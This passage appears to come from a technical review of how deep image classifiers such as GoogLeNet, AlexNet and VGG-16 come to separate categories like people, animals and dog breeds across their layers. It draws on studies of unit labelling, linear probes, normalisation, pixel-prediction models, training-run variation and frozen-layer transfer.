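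| Convolutional layer | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 18% | 21% | 0% | 9% |
| 3 | 11% | 17% | 3% | 28% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% | 4% | 33% |
| 5 | 5% | 9% | 6% | 45% |

Objects are the most common description from the third layer onwards, and parts never dominate. AlexNet has few, large layers, which may hide a stage where they do. The descriptions are also rough. Other workers accepted 76% to 91% of them, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 71% of the labels that Network Dissection produced automatically.

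Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts in their last convolutional layer than networks trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a scene consists of several objects, so recognising the objects helps to identify the scene. GoogLeNet had fewer kinds of detector than ResNet, DenseNet and VGG, but more than AlexNet. In a GoogLeNet trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, detectors for objects and scenes became more common in higher layers, as in the other networks. Zhou and colleagues chart this trend but don't list the counts for each module.

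One unit in module 4e of that GoogLeNet, number 225, responds to both horses and dogs. Scene labels don't name animals, but they include places where animals are common, such as pastures and corrals. The unit therefore probably arose because it helps predict labels for other things, like the people features in the ordinary GoogLeNet. Many units in 4e of the ImageNet version distinguish between species, but this one doesn't, so the training labels may affect how finely a layer divides animals more than whether it detects them. This is only one unit, but it fits Zhou and colleagues' other observation that several units became dog detectors when they continued training a scene network on ImageNet.

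The number of training images seems to matter less. Huh and colleagues trained AlexNet on 1,000, 500 or 250 images per class, then adapted it to detect 20 kinds of object, including people and dogs, in the PASCAL collection. Mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms, was 58.3, 57.0 and 54.6 respectively. Removing every ImageNet class that matched one of the 20 kinds, presumably including all the dog breeds, lowered it only from 58.3 to 57.8. A network that started from random weights scored 41.3. All these networks could still learn about dogs from the PASCAL pictures, so the scores show that the features learned from ImageNet were useful for detecting dogs, but not that dogs were already separable.

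### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout and batch normalisation, two common training techniques, change the units without changing the accuracy much. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity by its mean and spread over the current batch of images. Zhou and colleagues tested both on AlexNet, using Places205.

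Removing dropout lowered the network's top-1 accuracy from 50.0% to 49.2% and left the last convolutional layer with more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Adding batch normalisation raised accuracy to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of units that matched any concept. These differences in detector numbers are unlikely to be due to chance, because repeated runs of the standard version gave similar numbers.

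The loss of detectors doesn't mean that the categories became harder to separate. Suppose one rotates all of a layer's activation vectors by a matrix Q. A concept that one unit represented alone is now spread over many units, but a probe with weights w can simply rotate its weights too, because

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the probe's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer and retraining the layers above it. The rotation left 80% fewer kinds of detector, but the network was right 51.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. The researchers suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to drift into such rotated arrangements.

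Dogs may be equally separable in two versions of a network even if only one of them has a dog unit at a given layer. The original GoogLeNet came out before batch normalisation, which may be one reason so many of its units are easy to name.

### Predicting pixels instead of classes

The clearest exception to the rule that classes become more separable with depth is iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel of an image. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared it with three other large networks: DINOv2 (a transformer trained without labels), ViT (a transformer trained to classify ImageNet) and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network trained on the same task as ViT). Mahaut and Baroni trained linear probes on every layer for three image datasets, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and STL-10. The probes' accuracy rose steadily with depth in the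 other three networks, but in iGPT it started to fall about halfway through.

The training objective could explain this difference. The class of a picture, such as "dog", helps a model predict its pixels, so that information is useful in the middle layers. But the last layer has to output a pixel value, and nearby colours are more useful for that than the class. A classifier has to output the class itself, so training favours keeping that information through the last layers.

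A nearest-neighbour test gave a similar result. Mahaut and Baroni compared a photograph of a dog with 100,000 other images and found its closest neighbours at an early, a middle and a late layer of each network. At the early layers, the neighbours mostly shared the photograph's green background. At the middle layers, they were four-legged mammals, often dogs and often in the same position. At the late layers of DINOv2, ViT and ConvNeXt, all the neighbours were dogs, many of the same breed, while the neighbours at iGPT's late layer had no clear subject in common.

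The team also measured how often neighbouring images were alike in colour, texture or amount of edges. At early layers the figure was above 48% in all four networks, compared with 15% expected by chance. It fell with depth in the two classifiers, while in iGPT it rose to 51% in the middle layers and then declined slightly. DINOv2 kept both class information and these simple features to the end, so a network can separate the classes without losing the simple features.

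Different objectives may not be the only cause, because the networks also differ in size and training data, and ConvNeXt has a different design. The decline in iGPT may also not affect every class. When Mahaut and Baroni separately trained probes for single ImageNet classes, their iGPT example, apparently the bloodhound, became easier to detect with depth, apart from two small dips.

In the same test, ConvNeXt's accuracy for some classes jumped up and down between neighbouring layers. For one class, apparently pizza, it reached 100% early, fell to 50% and later spiked again. The team concludes that ConvNeXt's layers specialise in different subjects. But they tested the probes on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, about five images per class, so one or two mistakes could produce such jumps. Small samples can't explain why ConvNeXt's accuracy fluctuated more than that of the other networks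 in the same test, but its accuracy over all classes rose smoothly in the three other collections.

Training without labels doesn't always have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues studied networks, mostly versions of AlexNet, trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or colouring grey ones. They found many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, though the puzzle and colouring networks did have units that detected people's heads. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* describes a network whose layers were first trained without labels. This didn't make the classes more linearly separable, but they quickly became so once training with labels began. DINOv2 shows that classes can become separable without labels, as long as the task rewards features that differ between kinds of object.

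### GoogLeNet's auxiliary classifiers

GoogLeNet's two auxiliary classifiers, at modules 4a and 4d, resemble the branches in the AlexNet experiment, except that they predicted single classes instead of groups. Szegedy and colleagues expected them to improve class separation in the lower stages, among other things. Training the branch at 4a favors features from which a few more steps can identify the class.

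*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) reports on convolutional networks other than GoogLeNet whose layers were trained one after another, each with its own small classifier and no signal from a final output. With the simplest possible classifiers, linear separability rose faster over the early layers than it did with deeper classifiers, but levelled off at a lower value in the deep layers.

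GoogLeNet's side branches resemble the deeper kind, so they train the network to make classes separable at 4a by a small network, which isn't quite the same as making them separable by a linear probe. Their errors also counted for much less than those of the main output. The branches therefore probably make classes linearly separable somewhat earlier in the network, but the effect should be smaller than in layer-by-layer training.

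Tests found that the side branches help only slightly. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced Inception v3, reports that networks with and without a side branch improved at virtually the same rate until late in training, when the one with the branch became slightly better. This contradicts the original idea that the branches help early layers learn quickly. The paper argues that they instead act as regularisers, which reduce overfitting. *Interflow* (2021) puts the gain for GoogLeNet at about 0.5 percentage points and reports that one branch does almost as well as two.

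These tests measured accuracy at the output, not linear separability at 4a or 4d. The branches could make classes separable several layers earlier without making the output more accurate, if the later modules would otherwise have separated them anyway. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* also found that removing the lower of the two branches did not harm the final network. So even if the branch at 4a makes classes separable earlier, GoogLeNet doesn't seem to need the earlier separation.

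## Do pretrained and retrained models agree?

"Pretrained GoogLeNet" can mean any of several sets of weights from separate training runs. None of the studies described so far compares a pretrained GoogLeNet with one retrained on the same images to see whether people, animals or dogs separate at the same depth. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, how well each layer separates categories is very similar from one training run to another, but the clusters contain quite different images. A claim such as "people separate at 4b" may therefore be only roughly true of another set of weights.

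### Several networks with one name

The GoogLeNet in Caffe, a deep learning program from Berkeley, is a replication of the original and includes the two auxiliary classifiers. BAIR, the research group behind Caffe, states that Sergio Guadarrama trained the model on the 2012 ImageNet data "almost exactly as described" by Szegedy and colleagues. Intel's OpenVINO toolkit, which offers this version, lists a top-1 accuracy of 68.9% and a top-5 accuracy of 89.1%.

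Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has another version, with listed accuracies of 69.8% and 89.5%. PyTorch describes its weights as "ported from the original paper", but the paper contains a design and no weights, so this doesn't identify the training run. The model apparently came to torchvision through TensorFlow, perhaps from TensorFlow-Slim, a Google library with its own pretrained GoogLeNet. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* includes outputs for the two auxiliary classifiers, but the published weights may have been trained without them.

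A repository called *Inception* contains another reference network that accompanies the original paper. The Distill articles may have used this network's weights or those of a different version trained at Google.

The Caffe and torchvision versions differ by less than one percentage point in top-1 accuracy, or about 425 of the 50,000 validation images. Differences in how the images were prepared could explain some of this gap. The two models may disagree on many more images, because each can be right where the other is wrong. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that their intermediate layers are similar.

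The most likely difference in design is batch normalisation. The original network and the Caffe replication use an older technique, local response normalisation, which scales each value down when neighbouring channels are strongly active. The later versions in TensorFlow-Slim and torchvision normally use batch normalisation.

The evidence about GoogLeNet's layers comes from more than one version of the network. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used the Caffe weights when they found that dogs, and living things in general, lie together. The activation atlases and the dog-head circuit come from the Distill articles. Anyone who combines these findings into one account of GoogLeNet assumes that the versions agree.

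Unit numbers don't correspond between separately trained networks. Reordering a layer's units doesn't change the network's output if one reorders the next layer's weights to match, so training doesn't favor any particular order. In the network that Olah and colleagues studied, unit 418 of module 4b responds to dog heads. A second training run could put a similar unit in any of the 64 positions in the same branch, or spread the feature over several units.

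### The same network before training

A network's design and the pictures themselves could produce some separation between categories without any training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, checked this by comparing a pretrained VGG-16 to one with random weights.

For each layer, they measured the distances between the activation vectors of 1,000 pairs of validation images from the same ImageNet class and 1,000 pairs from different classes. They used the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. If F_same(d) is the share of same-class pairs closer together than d, and F_diff(d) is the share of different-class pairs closer than d, their categoricality index is the largest value of

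|F_same(d) − F_diff(d)|

over all distances d. If 70% of the same-class pairs but only 20% of the others are closer than some distance, the index is at least 0.5. With samples of this size, two identical distributions would give an index above 0.06 only about 5% of the time.

The index was flat across the layers of the untrained network. In the trained network, it was about the same as in the untrained one for the first convolutional layers, somewhat higher in the middle, much higher in the last convolutional layers, and highest in the last two fully connected layers. So the rise with depth in VGG-16 comes from training. A flat index can still be above zero, because pictures of the same class share colours and backgrounds even before a network processes them.

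The index covers all 1,000 classes, so it is a poor measure of any one group. Dog breeds make up 12% of the classes, so only about 14 of the 1,000 different-class pairs are expected to show two dog breeds. The index would hardly change if all the breeds were mixed together.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested cats and dogs in a much smaller network, with six convolutional layers, which they trained ten times from different random weights. They used artificial pictures that changed step by step from a dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog and back to the first dog. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring pictures were far apart only where the animal changed between cat and dog. In the first layers, the largest distance between neighbouring pictures came from a tongue sticking out. The last convolutional layers had a clear peak in distance at the boundary between cats and dogs, but also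 some differences among cats and among dogs. These results are averages over the ten runs, so they don't depend on a single set of starting weights.

A different experiment with random weights seems to show that untrained layers are much less useful. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, froze the first layers of an AlexNet-style network at random values and trained the rest on ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more.

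But with three random layers, training failed to converge, and the team suggests that other settings might work much better. Caron and colleagues also cite 12% accuracy for a classifier on an untrained AlexNet, so random layers keep some usable information. The failure is therefore better evidence that deep networks are hard to train on top of random layers than that categories are inseparable in those layers.

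### Similar curves, different clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, compared three training runs each of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, from different random starting weights. They trained the networks on parts of ImageNet with broader labels than usual. In one of these datasets, 13 labels each covered four of the original classes. For each broad label, they grouped the images' activation vectors into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the original classes.

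The broad labels didn't distinguish the classes within them, and GoogLeNet's labels similarly don't always distinguish pictures with people from pictures without them. The class "bow tie", for example, includes both.

At each layer, the clusters matched the original classes about equally well in all three runs. But when Nguyen and Kornblith used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters of two runs directly, they found little agreement at most layers. In VGG-16, agreement was usually highest at the first convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, it was relatively high at the start and near the end of the network.

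Two runs can do equally well and still disagree because they can make different mistakes. Suppose a broad label covers two equally large classes, and each run puts 75% of the images in the right cluster. If the mistakes are independent, the runs agree on 62.5% of the images (0.75² + 0.25²). When two clusterings each split the images into equal halves and agree on a share p of them, the adjusted Rand index is (2p − 1)². Each run would score 0.25 against the true classes but only 0.06 against the other run. If each run were right 95% of the time, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.66.

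By this calculation, runs should agree where the clusters match real classes well. Nguyen and Kornblith found this when they randomly assigned the original classes to the 13 labels, so that one label could cover unrelated things. The clusters in the last layers then matched the original classes much better, and runs agreed on them more.

The clustering method probably adds to the disagreement. It always divides the images into the requested number of clusters, even if they form one cloud without gaps. In that case, a small change in the activations can move many images from one cluster to another. This problem affects a linear probe less because the labels determine where its boundary should go. Low agreement between clusters therefore doesn't mean that probe accuracy would differ between runs.

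### What this means for people at 4b

The separation of people from animals between 4a and 4b was observed in the atlases of one trained network. Given the similar curves in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a retrained GoogLeNet would probably also separate people better in its middle modules than in its first ones. But the curves give little reason to expect that its atlas would have the same regions, or that the change would fall exactly between 4a and 4b.

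The best check would be to train several GoogLeNets from different random weights and probe layers 4a and 4b of each for the presence of a person. Suppose accuracy rose from 80% at 4a to 85% at 4b in the first network. If all the others gained between 4 and 6 points, the gain would come from the design and the training images. If their gains ranged from −2 to 12 points, the first network's gain could be due to its random starting weights. Redrawing one network's atlases several times would also show how much of the change comes from UMAP's layout.

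Batch normalisation could move the step even if the training images stayed the same. When Nguyen and Kornblith added it to VGG-16, the best match between clusters and classes occurred at an earlier layer but was no better than before. Layer normalisation, a related technique, improved the middle layers less. The researchers call these differences "somewhat perplexing" and know of no earlier work on them.

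If GoogLeNet behaves like VGG-16, people or dog breeds might form clusters earlier in the torchvision version than in the Caffe version. We can't infer from the VGG-16 result how many modules earlier, and that result concerns clusters, not probes. A researcher who finds people at 4a in one version and at 4b in the other should compare the two versions' normalisation before looking for a deeper explanation.

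### Keeping the lower layers and retraining the rest

Yosinski and colleagues tested how much a network's layers depend on the particular layers above them. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of a network, froze them, and trained new layers on top.

Even when the new layers learned from the same images as the old ones, the result was sometimes worse than the original network. Accuracy didn't fall when the team kept one or two layers. It did fall when they kept three to six, most at four and five and only slightly at six. The team concludes that neighbouring layers in the middle of a network adapt to each other during training in ways that the upper layers can't relearn alone. What a middle layer learns therefore depends partly on the particular training run.

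When the new layers learned the other half of the classes, the first two copied layers worked almost perfectly, the third slightly worse, and layers four to seven clearly worse. At layers three to five, most of the drop in performance came from separating layers that had adapted to each other. At layers six and seven, it came mainly from features too specific to the original classes.

Accuracy fell further when the two halves had less in common. In another version of the experiment, one half contained 551 classes of man-made things and the other 449 classes of natural things. With all the copied layers frozen, accuracy was 25 percentage points below that of a network trained entirely on the new half, compared with 8 points for the random halves. Each random half contains about 59 dog breeds, so features for dogs learned on one half remain useful for the other. The split between man-made and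 natural things puts all the breeds in the natural half.

This supports the idea that late layers contain features specific to kinds of things, while early layers are more general. It doesn't test whether a layer separates natural from man-made things. A network trained only on man-made things might still map all animals to one region of its activation space, even if its features distinguished poorly between animals.

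Some effects of the earlier training also remain after fine-tuning. Networks that started with layers copied from the other half, and then adjusted all their layers, were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained only on the new half. With at least five copied layers, the gain was 2.1 points. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks that started with layers from the same half and trained just as long didn't show it. Testing whether two independent runs agree therefore requires a GoogLeNet retrained from random weights rather than a fine-tuned one.

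### Detecting animals with fewer layers

In *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, Jérémie and Perrinet (2023) fine-tuned VGG-16 to answer only whether a picture contains an animal. They used 2,000 ImageNet pictures for training and 1,200 for testing, half of them with animals. They didn't count people as animals, and many ImageNet pictures of objects also show people, so the network had to learn to answer "no" to some pictures of people.

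The table shows the accuracy of several versions on the test pictures.

| Version of VGG-16 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original network, with the probabilities of all animal classes added up | 99% |
| Only the last layer retrained | 97% |
| All layers retrained, starting from the pretrained weights | 96% |
| Whole network trained from random weights | 64% |

The one-point difference between retraining one layer and retraining all of them is too small to interpret, because the standard error of each figure is about half a point. Jérémie and Perrinet attribute the low accuracy of the network trained from random weights to the limits they set on computation. The 2,000 pictures are also very few for a network of this size, so the result doesn't show that its design is unsuited to the task. A fair comparison between pretrained and retrained networks needs the same images and enough training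 for both.

The researchers also trained a version on an arbitrary division, with 500 randomly chosen classes on one side. It did about as badly as the network that started from random weights. Pretraining had therefore prepared the network to separate animals from other things, but not to divide the classes in just any way. The arbitrary task is also harder because a network with about two training pictures per class can't learn separately which side each class is on. In the animal task, fur or eyes can help it recognise an animal from a class it has hardly seen.

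In another experiment, the researchers removed between one and twelve of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, starting from the top, and retrained each shortened network to detect animals. Accuracy stayed near the 84% that an older model of human vision had reached on a different set of pictures, dropping slightly as the network shrank from four convolutional layers to one. A graph shows the accuracy at each depth. The researchers had also retrained VGG-16 to detect artefacts, but they didn't remove layers for that task.

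This seems to support the claim by Alsallakh and colleagues that early layers separate broad groups well, and to conflict with the steady rise that Eberhardt and colleagues measured in the same kind of network. However, the classifiers differ, because the shortened networks kept VGG-16's fully connected layers above the remaining convolutions, and these layers can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. Eberhardt and colleagues also controlled their pictures more strictly.

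Part of the accuracy came from recognising artefacts instead of animals. Most of the pictures without animals showed artefacts, so a network could do well by labelling pictures of artefacts as non-animal. When Jérémie and Perrinet excluded artefacts from the non-animal pictures, accuracy fell but stayed above 80%. That test used the full network, so it doesn't show how much the shortened networks relied on detecting artefacts.

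The shortened networks were also less robust. On pictures rotated to various angles, the full network was right 91% of the time, compared with 73% for a version with only five convolutional layers. An early layer can thus be good enough for upright animals but not for rotated ones, so the depth at which animals count as separable depends on whether the researcher requires the network to handle rotation.

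Jérémie and Perrinet estimated the size of the useful features by cutting pictures into squares and shuffling them. The networks remained accurate with squares of 64 by 64 pixels, but their accuracy dropped sharply with squares of 32 by 32. Much of the evidence for an animal therefore fits into a fairly small patch. In GoogLeNet, a value at 3a can depend on a patch of up to 59 by 59 pixels, which is large enough to detect such features, though this doesn't show that training has produced them.

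### Frozen layers on medical images

The best layer can be much earlier when the pictures are unrelated to ImageNet. Tamaki, Sonoyama and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-Aided Colorectal Tumor Classification in NBI Endoscopy Using CNN Features*, used pretrained networks to sort 908 image patches of colorectal tumours into three medical types, which differ in the texture of the surface and its blood vessels. They kept the networks unchanged, trained a linear support vector machine on each layer and tested it with ten-fold cross-validation.

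| Network | Best layer | Accuracy (± standard deviation over the ten parts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Pooling after the second convolution | 94.1 ± 3.7% |
| CaffeNet | Third convolution | 96.8 ± 2.0% |
| GoogLeNet (Caffe version) | Pooling after modules 3a and 3b | 96.9 ± 1.3% |

The same kind of classifier reached only 59% on the raw pixels. In GoogLeNet, accuracy was 96.7% after module 4a and lower in later modules. The two best layers differ by about two of the 908 patches, so the experiment can't establish that accuracy peaks before 4a. The results suggest that the later modules add nothing for this task.

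AlexNet and CaffeNet were trained separately and have nearly the same design, differing in the order of pooling and normalisation. Their best layers are one convolution apart, but neighbouring layers did almost as well in both networks, so the exact position of the best layer means little. The same caution applies to comparing the best modules of two GoogLeNets.

Tamaki and colleagues suggest that two or three convolutional layers are enough because the task depends on fine texture, which further convolutions can blur. Older hand-designed methods, which used a similarly short sequence of filtering and pooling, did just as well, reaching 97.2% at best.

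Love, Guest and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Networks as Models of Human and Animal Categorization*, tested Inception v3 on the same normal and abnormal cardiograms that members of the team had used to train pigeons. The two types were distinguishable at the output, at much lower layers and at the input. The paper gives no accuracies, so it doesn't show whether any later layer did better than the input. The network had serious trouble with greyscale images after training on colour ones, which fits the team's conclusion that basic properties such as colour were enough for this task.

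The best depth depends on the task because the network must have already computed the features that distinguish the groups, but not yet discarded them. Features for dog breeds take many layers to compute, and GoogLeNet's output depends on them, so training tends to preserve them to the end. The texture of a tumour takes few layers to compute, and none of the 1,000 classes depends on it directly, so later layers can discard it without making the network worse at classifying them.

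People could fall somewhere in between. Their presence helps GoogLeNet recognise clothes and instruments, but its output doesn't have to indicate whether a person is present. Once the later modules have used a face as evidence for a bow tie, they no longer need to represent the face separately. The earlier probes for concepts such as people became more accurate with depth, so they show no sign of a decline in later modules. To rule one out, a researcher would have to keep probing through 5b instead of stopping at the first module that passes a chosen accuracy.
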